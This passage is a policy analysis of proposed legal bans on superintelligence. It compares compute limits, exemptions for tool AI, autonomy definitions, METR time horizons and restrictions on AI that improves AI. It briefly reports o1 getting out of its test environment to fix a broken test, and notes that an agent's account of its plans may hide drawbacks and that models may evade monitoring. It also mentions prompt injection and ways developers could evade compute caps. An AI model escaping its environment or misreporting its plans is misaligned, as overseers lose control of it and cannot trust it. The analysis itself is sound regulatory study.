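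On that estimate, a cap of 10^24 set in December 2026 would allow models by early 2029 that are as capable as those that took 10^25 when it was set. This may well happen sooner, because MIRI says that in more recent data the trend "appears to be much faster", though it gives no new rate. If the compute needed fell fivefold a year, it would take about 17 months, and if it fell tenfold, 12 months. Aguirre cites an older figure for image recognition, 2.5-fold a year, which gives two and a half years.

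The margin in the MIRI draft was small by this measure. DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, took about three times as much training compute as the limit allows. If the compute needed to match a model falls threefold a year, a developer could have matched DeepSeek-V3 within the limit by the end of 2025, weeks after MIRI published the draft. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in August 2025, took about five times the limit, so the same calculation gives early 2027. The MIRI team expected some of this and set the limit low partly because it imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years later.

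An average rate also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Regulators would have time to respond to a steady trend, but a discovery like the transformer might give them almost no warning. Approaches other than deep learning might need so little compute that the limit would hardly matter.

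Other laws that use compute thresholds have the same problems. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned in comments on a Californian report that numerical thresholds are "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete". An outdated threshold is more serious in a ban than in a disclosure law, because it could permit the system the ban was written to prevent rather than just let some disclosures go unmade.

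### Learning from a larger model

A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its much larger reasoning model R1. DeepSeek reported that one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests.

The final stage of distillation can take very little compute. If a developer trains a model of that size on 10 billion tokens of a larger model's reasoning, the formula gives about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters. Generating the examples does not change any model's parameters, so on a plain reading neither that step nor the larger model's own training would count towards the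 smaller model's total.

Aguirre proposes defining a model's training compute as all the computation that could have affected it, including data preparation and the training of any other model whose output it learned from. If a small model learned from GPT-4's output, the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4 would count toward the small model's total. The small model would still be below the threshold for prohibition, but its developer would have to report it.

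It is hard to know which earlier models' training compute to count. Much of the internet now contains AI-written text, so a small spam filter trained on a large collection of web pages might learn from the output of fifty separate models of GPT-4's size. Training those models took about 10^27 FLOP in total, so the filter would reach Aguirre's cap. Under his rule, the count ends where a person has made "a significant change to the input". That would exclude a heavily edited article, but perhaps not a chatbot's answer pasted unchanged into a forum. The developer could rarely tell whether a person had edited the text.

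The rule can also undercount compute. If a developer trains many trial versions and discards most of them "on the basis of human judgment", the compute spent on the discarded versions doesn't count, though it apparently would if an automated search had chosen the same version. The MIRI draft handles this better by expressly including large searches for good training settings, as long as they update a model's parameters. A drafter could combine MIRI's treatment of trials with Aguirre's treatment of distillation, limiting the latter to cases where a developer deliberately used another model's output.

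### Further training after release

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can train it further. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on this further training. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights already public, but they think an agreement could prevent large changes to those weights.

That limit still allows a lot of training. 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion tokens, far more text than a company would normally need to make a medical assistant. But the limit would probably have stopped DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3 further. The draft's rounded figures for the two models differ by about 10^24 FLOP, so even allowing for the rounding, the extra training seems to have taken several times the permitted amount.

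Developers may be able to avoid the limit by splitting training into successive runs, because the draft applies its limits to "any training run" and has no express rule for adding runs together. A developer could improve an old model with one hundred separate runs, each just under 10^22 FLOP, and argue that none needed approval. The total would be almost 10^24 FLOP, nearly ten times the limit on further training. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft lets people keep outside monitored facilities, could finish one such run in about a week, so the whole series would take roughly two years. An inspector could reply that the hundred runs were one process, and an explicit rule to that effect would make the agreement clearer.

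Aguirre's rule closes this gap by counting a fine-tuned model's original training compute as well as everything added later. California's law also includes later fine-tuning in its total. But a model that was already close to the limit could then be given almost no further training to specialise it. A hospital group that started from a model trained with 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP could add only 10^25 FLOP before reaching Aguirre's cap, though that would be ample for most medical work.

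### More computation in use

A model can do better on hard problems by using more computation when it answers, either to write out a long chain of reasoning or to try many solutions and choose the best. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made this approach prominent. This computation doesn't add to the model's training compute, so a training limit applies in the same way whether the model spends a second or a week on a problem.

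Aguirre addresses this by applying his cap of 10^27 to all the computation behind an output, including the computation used to produce it, and by adding a second cap that limits running speed to 10^20 FLOP per second. A system running at that maximum speed would use up 10^27 operations in about 116 days. The speed cap is high, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100 chips at full speed. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token, so a system built on it could in principle produce around 700 million tokens a second without exceeding the cap. An agent could do a great deal of harm at a small fraction of that speed.

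The MIRI draft has no comparable cap on use. It would require inspectors to verify that monitored chips were not doing prohibited work, but Scher and colleagues admit that this is much harder than detecting a new training run. They could tolerate this weakness because in August 2025 it was not clear that existing models could advance superintelligence much just by running. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI had helped double the pace of progress at Anthropic, which makes that assumption doubtful. If existing models can now do useful AI research, letting everyone keep running them leaves a larger gap in the agreement than when MIRI drafted it.

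### Lowering the limit and restricting research

The drafters anticipated most of these problems. Aguirre would allow an international agency to lower the cap to make up for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could prove that larger systems were safe. The MIRI draft also allows its limits to change, but the United States and China can each block a change.

A falling limit creates a different problem, because it restricts a growing number of narrow systems. If algorithms improved threefold a year, officials would have to cut a limit of 10^24 to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and 1.2 × 10^22 after four to keep the permitted level of ability constant. By then, GraphCast would be close to being banned. Weather and protein models might also become more efficient, but not necessarily at the same rate as language models.

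Enforcement would also become harder, because training with a few dozen chips is much easier to hide than training with 100,000. Scher and colleagues calculate that the size of cluster inspectors must find would shrink threefold a year, along with the necessary compute. If it started at 16 H100s, it would fall to about five after one year and two after two years. They write that ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it worked.

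They would therefore try to stop the algorithms from improving. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or "dramatically reduce the computational resources" it needs. It also covers research into more efficient AI chips and methods of spreading training across unmonitored sites. For runs above 10^22, inspectors would check that developers used only techniques on an approved list. *The Closing Window* (2026) bases its plan for restraining AI on the same combination of a compute limit, monitored chips and research controls. It argues that avoiding training dangerous models would cost far less than containing them afterwards.

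Research controls would make a compute limit more reliable, but they would remove much of the certainty that made it attractive. Suppose a university team trains only tiny language models, each with less than 10^22 FLOP, and discovers how to train them with a tenth of the usual compute. None of its training runs would need approval, but the work could still be restricted research because a larger laboratory could use the method to build a far stronger model. The team would have to ask officials whether its project was legal, just as it would under a definition without a compute limit.

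Scher and colleagues think the controls are enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview many of them and track their employment. This argument was reasonable when people did nearly all of the research. MIRI itself notes that the restrictions would be harder to verify if AI systems that can do AI research became widespread.

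### Compute without a limit in the UK bill

ControlAI's UK draft regulates compute but does not use it to decide which AI is legal. Section 4 creates a category of "precursor resources", meaning measurable inputs that are essential to a process contributing to superintelligence. The Secretary of State, a senior minister, must list compute as a precursor resource and may add others.

The draft defines compute as capacity, meaning how fast hardware can work, not how many operations went into a particular model. The definition covers chips and systems designed or configured "primarily" to speed up AI. A gaming computer would normally fall outside it because the graphics card is mainly for games, but a room full of the same cards set up to train models would be covered.

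Section 12 allows the Secretary of State to designate suppliers of compute, starting with those that have a significant share of the national total. A designated supplier must keep a register of its customers, recording how much compute each one receives and, as far as the supplier knows, what it is for. It must also regularly report its total capacity and its largest customers to the government. Any supplier, designated or not, must report if it suspects that someone is using its compute for an offence under the bill. A supplier that fails to meet these duties without a reasonable excuse can face a civil penalty.

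These sections don't prohibit owning or using a particular amount of compute, or exempt developers who use very little. A company could legally train a model with 10^28 FLOP if the model fell outside the definition of superintelligence and the work broke none of the rules on precursors. A company could also commit the main offence with only 10^21 FLOP by setting out to make a small model better at hacking. The bill therefore avoids the problem of the outdated threshold, because developers could not escape its rules by using a more efficient algorithm. ESM3 and Evo 2 would not be illegal merely because they were large.

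The drawback of the UK draft's approach is that small developers have no compute limit to rely on. A start-up that calculates its planned run will take 5 × 10^21 FLOP knows that the run itself needs no permission under the MIRI draft, but under the UK draft it must consider what the model might learn to do. Section 13 comes closest to a limit, since it lets regulations set "thresholds or indicators" that count as evidence of a material improvement in a precursor skill. A minister could perhaps use training compute as one of them. But such evidence is not conclusive, and the section does not say that staying below a threshold would protect a developer.

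## Exempting AI that does not act on its own

A compute limit applies equally to a model whether it answers questions or runs a company's bank account. A person who reads an AI system's answer before deciding what to do can ignore bad advice, but a system that sends emails and moves money itself may do damage before anyone checks. A ban could therefore exempt AI that only answers questions. Both this idea and the main objections to it predate all five texts.

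### The case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the institute, now called MIRI. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI.

His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driver to follow it or not. Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that share a first step:

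1. Both calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data.
2. An agent then carries out the action. A tool displays it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives.

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can program the AI to display the result instead of acting on it. Nothing in the tool then directs it to increase the quantity in the real world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick the user. He also thought, without great confidence, that any intelligent system must score its options before acting. If so, even a very general AI could run as a tool, which would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe".

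Some people told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data to score its options well, and that gathering data is itself an action. He replied that the tool could work from the data it had and recommend what to collect next. Others expected people to build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that this called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. A ban that exempted tools would be one such measure.

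### Why tools tend to become agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs would lose to agent AIs for two reasons.

The first is economic, because a person who must approve each decision slows the system down. If human approval takes up half of a trading algorithm's decision time, removing every other delay can at most double its speed. The overseer also contributes less as the AI improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, players at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later they picked from the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes. Branwen expected buyers to prefer agents for these reasons.

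The second reason is that agents can become more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can by answering and taking no other action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool if it learns when not to act. It may well be better, because it can choose what to learn from. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and tried positions that were not in the human games.

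*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan should consider all its user's resources. The most capable of these may be the AI itself, so the best plan it can recommend might be to let it act on its own.

Language models are partial evidence against Branwen's second argument, since they acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text they did not choose. But Branwen later noted how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Developers have since added a lot of trial-and-error training, which has driven gains in programming and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model trained this way may still only write proofs, so the argument is stronger as a prediction of how developers will train models than of what they will let those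 models do.

An exemption for tools might still work despite the economic argument, because a criminal penalty changes what is profitable. Branwen accepts that regulation might slow or stop the adoption of agents but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Drafters should therefore expect companies to make their tools as much like agents as the definition allows.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, is more pessimistic. It argues that engineers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one, because training an AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. One example it gives is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. But OpenAI had given o1 a computer to operate and a goal to reach, so the incident is better evidence about agents than about models that can only answer questions.

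### A predictor without goals

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would be highly capable but have no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a formal safety argument for its central part, the Predictor. LawZero, a Canadian non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing Scientist AI.

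The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given some context. Two features of its training are meant to keep it from acquiring goals. First, its training data distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If a person in the data writes about wanting power, the Predictor should treat this as a fact about that person that needs explaining, not an example to imitate. Second, the training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Developers of ordinary chatbots reward answers that people like, which Bengio and colleagues think encourages a model to influence people instead of informing them.

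Separate software decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much more likely a specified harm would be if the system answered than if it did not. If the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 without an answer and 1 in 1,000 with one, answering multiplies the odds by about ten. The software withholds any answer that raises the odds by more than a set limit.

A dangerous Predictor could pass this check only by underestimating harm consistently across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few of the networks that training could produce would do this, and that nothing in the training favours those few. They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

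The proof does not cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, or agents built on top of it. Bengio and colleagues specify what labelling the training data must achieve, but do not give a finished method for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. It also says LawZero is now researching agents based on the Predictor.

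The design suggests that a ban could exempt systems whose training never rewards them for the effects of their answers. Inspectors could check this in the developer's code before training starts. But almost no current chatbot would qualify, because developers train nearly all of them on human approval. The exemption also wouldn't stop a user from repeatedly asking an exempt system what an agent would do next and then doing it.

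### How section 5(4) defines independence

Autonomy matters most in two of the five texts. Aguirre makes it one of three properties that AI must not combine, and ControlAI's UK draft includes it in the definition of every precursor skill. Under section 5(4), a system has a skill "independently" if it can exercise the skill when a person's involvement is:

- "nominal or perfunctory";
- limited to providing resources, access or execution at the system's direction; or
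- otherwise too slight to count as meaningful direction or control over the material steps.

Section 3 can cover a system that only answers questions, so tools have no general exemption. An agent that sorted photographs all year without supervision, however, would have no precursor skill.

The second item on the list departs from Karnofsky's distinction. If someone breaks into a network by typing in each command a chatbot suggests, Karnofsky would call the chatbot a tool because it only displayed text. Under the UK draft, the chatbot can carry out a cyberattack independently, because the person only executed its commands. This wording stops a company from getting an agent classed as a tool by hiring people to enter its commands.

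If an employee approves every step of a hacking agent's work without reading any of it, the human involvement is perfunctory, so the agent has the skill independently. The result is less obvious if the company replaces that employee with someone who reads everything and often refuses. Section 5(4) depends on what the system "is capable of" with perfunctory involvement, however closely people actually supervise it. On a literal reading, the agent still has the skill independently, because it could do the same work under the careless employee.

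That reading would make the rule fairly easy to enforce. An inspector could run the agent with a script that answered "yes" to every request and see whether the agent succeeded, without having to judge how attentive anyone was. Complying would be much harder for a developer, because the system would have to fail without a person's judgement. In 2025 OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator had a mode for sensitive sites that paused if the user became inactive or left the page. Such a feature can keep people at the screen but can't ensure that they use their judgement.

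A court might prefer a narrower reading that gave some credit for real supervision. But even a careful supervisor often relies on the agent's own account of its plans. Branwen cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that this account may leave out a drawback that matters to people.

An agent that works for hours between approvals raises a different problem. Suppose an employee of a security company approves a plan, and the agent spends the next four hours trying 400 ways into a test network before reporting back that one worked. The employee read the plan and chose the target, so their involvement was more than nominal. Whether it was enough depends on which steps were "material", a word the draft does not define here. If only the plan was material, the employee was in control. But the clause refers to the steps "by which the relevant outcome is achieved", and the agent chose all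 400 attempts itself, so a court would probably find that it acted independently.

The draft sets no maximum time between approvals. Its separate test of "material autonomy" in AI research checks whether a person approves each material stage before it begins. With a similar rule here, companies would at least know when to stop and ask for approval.

Aguirre also relies on "meaningful human control", which he explains more fully in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that people should be closely involved and make the key decisions themselves. If a system does act alone, its developer should guarantee limits on what it can do, stating the probability of a failure and a reason to believe that figure. For example, if an agent takes a seriously wrong action once in 10,000 steps, the chance of at least one in a 400-step session is about 4%. A regulator could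 compare that figure with a legal maximum. A reliable figure is hard to get, however, and Aguirre describes the method he prefers, mathematically proving how a program will behave, as "very ambitious".

### The same model inside a scaffold

It is hard to say how autonomous a model is, because the answer depends mostly on the software around it. A simple scaffold turns a model into an agent as follows:

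1. It sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and an email account.
2. The model replies with text, which may include a request to use one of the tools.
3. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the text.
4. It sends the longer text back to the model, and repeats the process until the model reports that it has finished.

A basic chat program uses the same weights but leaves out the third step and shows the reply to a person. Adding that step can take very little code. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a developer released Auto-GPT, a free scaffold that includes it. Programmers can replace an instruction to act with an instruction to display, as Karnofsky said, but other programmers can change it back just as easily.

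Software around a model can also remove abilities, for instance by monitoring the model's reasoning and blocking some actions. But Mateusz warns in *Bounded AI might be viable* that such restrictions work only if the model is not capable enough to get around them.

An exemption for models that do not act would cover either every language model or none. If the exemption applied to systems instead, a company could sell a strong model as a chat product and leave customers to add the scaffold that lets it act. The UK draft appears to address this by making those customers liable, since a scaffold that let a chat model break into networks without human help would probably count as a material improvement in a precursor skill. A hobbyist who wrote such a scaffold could then commit the main offence without having trained a model.

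Enforcing this would depend on who holds the model's weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can look for the long, regular exchanges that a scaffold produces and cut off the customer. If the weights are public, people can run a scaffold on their own computers, where the company can't see those exchanges.

### Five levels of autonomy

A drafter who wanted something more precise than "independently" could use a published scale. In 2025 Kevin Feng and two colleagues at the University of Washington proposed five levels, based on the role left to the user. The example of booking a holiday is only an illustration:

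| Level | User's role | Booking a holiday |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the booking and asks for help when needed |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent share the work and can take over from each other |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks about the user's preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything, asking only before it pays or when it is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books and pays, and the user can watch or stop it |

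A law banning systems above level 3 would ban a robot vacuum cleaner, which runs at level 5, but might allow a model that could plan a coup, if that model ran at level 1. One product can also offer several levels in its settings, and a user who approves everything without reading it turns level 4 into level 5.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from what an agent can do. They suggest certificates that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. This use of the scale is more promising because an official could allow a weak agent to run at level 5 and keep a strong one at level 2. The official would still have to decide how strong each agent was.

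### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR measures the length of task that an AI agent can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to do it. They then run the agent on the same tasks and fit a curve to the results. In simplified form, the probability of success is

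p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's "50% time horizon". When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. If β is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long, so a law using this measure would have to specify the success rate as well as the number of hours.

METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year, from 40 hours to 400.

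Unlike a compute limit, a limit on an agent's time horizon would not loosen as algorithms improve, because it is based on what the agent can do, regardless of how much computation its training took.

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete. METR warns that it is not how long an agent can act by itself, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A program that sent fraudulent emails unsupervised for a year might therefore need a horizon of only a few minutes, while a model that answered one very hard question in a chat window might need a horizon of weeks.

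The measurements are also too imprecise for a criminal limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that in March METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Under a legal limit of 24 hours, nobody could have been confident whether the model was legal. METR has since added much longer tasks, but the figures for how long tasks take humans remain a source of error. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of treating those figures changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in them could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then mean anything from 17 to 92 hours.

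The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legislator who set a limit at a round number might have little idea how much additional ability it allowed.

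Most of METR's tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, and have answers that a computer can check. Models do worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A model could exceed a one-week limit on software tasks and still fail at another kind of task that takes a person a morning, so the choice of tasks would partly determine which models were legal.

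The choice of scaffold would also matter. METR tests each model with a scaffold that it selects and adjusts for that model, and a full evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks. A regulator could use the results to decide which systems to examine more closely. But to enforce a fixed limit, it would have to find the best scaffold for every model and repeat the test whenever someone wrote a better one.

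### Personal agents

Millions of people now use personal AI agents that browse the web, write email and buy things. A ban that exempted only question-answering AI would make these agents illegal.

An agent with a saved bank card works perfectly well if the user taps "confirm" without looking, so on a literal reading of section 5(4) of the UK draft, it has the financial precursor skill. As with the bank's trading system, the draft would let people own such an agent but might make improving it a crime. A fairly simple fix would be to set a minimum sum or exclude purchases within a spending limit chosen by the user.

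How much people would lose if these agents became tools again depends on the task. Suppose booking a trip by hand takes 17 minutes of searching and 3 minutes of checking and paying. A tool that did all the searching would save 85% of the time, and the user might want to check the dates anyway. But a shopkeeper with 300 invoices to query would spend two and a half hours approving the emails at 30 seconds each. People who can't easily use a keyboard or read a screen would lose more, because the final few clicks may be the hardest part for them.

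The benefit to the public is less certain. One shopping agent doesn't threaten a government, but several million copies of the same model with access to people's email and payment details would be more worrying if the model had its own goals or if criminals took control of it. Agents that read web pages are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page for the agent to follow. Hidden instructions can also fool a system that only answers questions, but that system can't make payments.

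Safeguards that increase with the risk would restrict users less than a ban. Mateusz describes a computer assistant that operates under few safeguards for routine jobs, such as tidying folders, and under more as the possible damage grows. Its internet access would be limited and closely supervised, which would rule out much of what people use personal agents for. A legislator could instead allow browsing, cap the assistant's spending and require confirmation before it does anything irreversible, though someone could still run the same model in a scaffold without those limits.

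## Excluding AI that improves AI

Limits on an AI system's abilities or autonomy work only if the system stays roughly as it was when inspectors checked it. They also depend on the next system arriving slowly enough for officials to react. AI that can do AI research could undermine both conditions, for example by finding a training method that makes a capped amount of computation ten times as effective.

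Andrea Miotti said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the ControlAI plan has a rule against AI that improves AI because such AI could nullify every other safeguard, and people would have little chance of keeping up with it. Both national bills also emphasize this restriction. Automated AI research is the only research aim that the UK draft requires the Home Secretary to restrict, and it comes first in the US bill's list of forbidden traits.

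But AI companies already use AI to build AI. According to Anthropic, its model Claude writes much of the company's code while engineers direct and review it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The increase began in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and became steeper in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Because Claude moved gradually from assisting engineers to working more independently, any legal line between the two will be partly arbitrary.

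### "Found systems" in the ControlAI plan

The ControlAI plan limits its rule to "found systems", a term ControlAI coined for AI that developers find through mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. A language model is a found system because training sets its parameters, but a tax program that someone wrote line by line is not, however complicated it is.

The rule bars found systems from improving other found systems. People may still improve AI themselves, or use handwritten code to optimise other handwritten code. Miotti said the clear case he wanted to prevent was GPT-4 helping "considerably" with the development of GPT-5. A developer could still use AI to transcribe a meeting about its next model.

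When ControlAI announced the plan, a reader objected online that this rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful, and doubted that it dealt with many dangers the plan's other rules missed. ControlAI replied that the definition of found systems made the rule much less burdensome, because it would affect only a very small share of AI activities and leave most harmless software alone. In a further comment, someone asked whether nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, would count as a found system.

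It would, and Miotti used ChatGPT as an example. The definition therefore exempts ordinary software but very little modern AI, and how much the rule restricts depends on what counts as "improving" a system. The podcast's interviewer asked about an OpenAI researcher who uses code written by a language model to improve OpenAI's systems. Miotti replied that this was a matter of degree, that the danger grew as people delegated more to the machine, and that courts would settle the edge cases.

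If courts banned AI companies from using AI to help write code, the companies would have to give up the way they now write software. But if courts allowed it whenever a person checked the code, a company could legally speed up its research a great deal.

The code in that example also falls between ControlAI's two categories. The researcher did not write it by hand, but it is readable code rather than optimised parameters. OpenAI could argue that the language model only wrote a script, and that the script improved the next model. A drafter could close this gap by covering indirect improvements, but that would make the rule broader and more burdensome.

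### Six kinds of research in the UK draft

Section 6 of ControlAI's UK draft defines the research instead of the system. It creates a category of "precursor accelerants", meaning scientific or technological aims that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. Automated AI research is the aim of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI research "to a substantial extent". The draft lists six kinds of work as examples:

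- choosing or refining research questions, model designs, training methods, evaluations or experiments;
- designing, building, training, testing or optimising AI systems or their components;
- collecting or generating data or training signals to improve AI;
- designing or changing the feedback, rewards or self-correction used in AI;
- managing or carrying out whole research or engineering projects in AI; and
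- designing, optimising, testing or making hardware intended mainly for AI.

The list covers nearly everything an AI laboratory does. Including data generation is useful because distillation can get around a compute limit. But it has no exception for safety research. An AI system that designed its own experiments to test whether other models were deceptive would fall under the list's first category.

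The restriction also applies when the AI under development is neither general nor dangerous. A spam filter is probably an AI system under section 2, so an agent that redesigned a hospital's spam filter overnight might be doing automated AI research. ControlAI's earlier rule has the same problem, because a spam filter that learned from examples is also a found system. A drafter could fix both rules by restricting only research that improves general-purpose AI.

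With so broad a list, the words "material autonomy" have to keep ordinary work legal. A system has material autonomy only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
2. No person has specified or approved them "in advance of each material stage" of direction or design.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a language model better at French and leaves the agent alone for a week. It chooses the data, changes the training method and runs 40 experiments. It meets both conditions. If the agent instead sends the engineer a plan every morning and waits for approval, it meets only the first condition, so the work is legal.

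The second version may produce the same model, a day or two later. The engineer might not understand the plans well enough to object to them. For the precursor skills, such as hacking, section 5 disregards a person's involvement if it is "nominal or perfunctory", but section 6 does not repeat those words. A company could argue that Parliament left them out on purpose, and that a click on "approve" is enough. A court might still require the person to consider the plan, but ControlAI could avoid the argument by copying the phrase into section 6.

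Section 5 depends on what a system can do, while section 6 requires it to be "acting" with material autonomy. This difference also helps developers, because the same model could be legal in a laboratory that approves each stage and illegal in one that doesn't.

Section 14 makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities that fit the description of an accelerant. Section 7 also counts those activities as facilitating superintelligence, so a prosecutor could charge the same work under either section, with the same maximum penalties. The draft is less clear about whether someone who only uses an automated researcher commits an offence. It defines the accelerant as the objective of "enabling" AI systems to do research, which describes a company that builds an automated researcher better than one that rents it.

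The published draft also contains some mistakes. For example, its definition of material autonomy refers to research described in "subsection (3)", which is the definition itself, when it must mean subsection (2). British courts can correct obvious mistakes, but it would be safer to fix this one in the draft because the clause determines who is a criminal.

### "Automate or greatly accelerate" in the US bill

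The much shorter American wording forbids a system that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The official one-page summary by Sanders and Casar does not mention this criterion, which may outlaw more existing AI than anything the summary does mention.

Because the American clause tests what a system can do, it does not matter how anyone uses it. A web design firm might use a coding assistant only to build shopping pages. If the assistant could greatly accelerate AI research in other hands, the firm would be breaking the law by possessing it. The firm would not violate section 6 of the UK draft, because it does no AI research. Human approval makes no difference under the American clause either, because a model that speeds up a closely supervised team still accelerates research.

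Reason reports that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The missing definition probably matters little in the September text, where the prohibition depends on the six listed traits, but it would matter a great deal in a bill about recursive self-improvement alone.

Casar proposed such a bill in November. On the 6th, the day after METR published its assessment of research at Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. In a later interview on the podcast *Machine Gods*, he said "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated" until there was better control of the situation. Taken literally, that describes a temporary restriction that might permit some self-improvement, whereas the September bill's ban on precursor traits is permanent and absolute. He was speaking off the cuff, though, and may not have intended that distinction.

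The politics have become more favourable to him. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the incoming Democratic majority in Congress seemed eager to regulate AI, but that moderate Democrats might not support the September bill. They might accept a shorter bill more easily. It would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

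The short bill's drafters could copy the existing trait, but the bill would then ban many of the same coding assistants as the long one. They could instead define recursive self-improvement strictly, as a system designing and training its successor without human help. That would permit the assistants, but it would also let today's leading laboratories continue their work, because people still direct the most important parts of it. A useful definition would fall between these two, and the British idea of requiring approval at each stage is one starting point.

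### Four systems near the line

The simplest borderline system is a program that tunes training settings. Before training a model, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. A tuning program tries many combinations and keeps the best. Some programs choose combinations at random, while others use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose what to try next.

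A tuner that picks settings at random is handwritten software and does not adapt, so neither ControlAI text applies to it. The statistical model in a Bayesian tuner is, strictly speaking, something mathematical optimisation has found, though ControlAI is very unlikely to want it banned. Under the UK draft, an engineer who sets the goal and the range of settings before the search has arguably specified the method in advance. The American clause refers to the "process" of AI research, but tuning automates only one small step of that process.

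The three texts differ more sharply on a coding assistant used by AI engineers. The ControlAI plan bans the assistant if it helps considerably with the next model. The UK draft permits it as long as people approve each stage, and the US bill probably bans it outright.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works with less supervision than a typical assistant:

1. An engineer supplies a working program and an automatic test that scores it.
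2. AlphaEvolve gives promising versions of the program to Google's Gemini models, which suggest changes.
3. It runs the changed programs and scores them with the test.
4. It keeps the best ones and repeats the process.

Google reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. It had also simplified a circuit in a forthcoming version of the TPU, Google's AI chip, and found a way to schedule jobs that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

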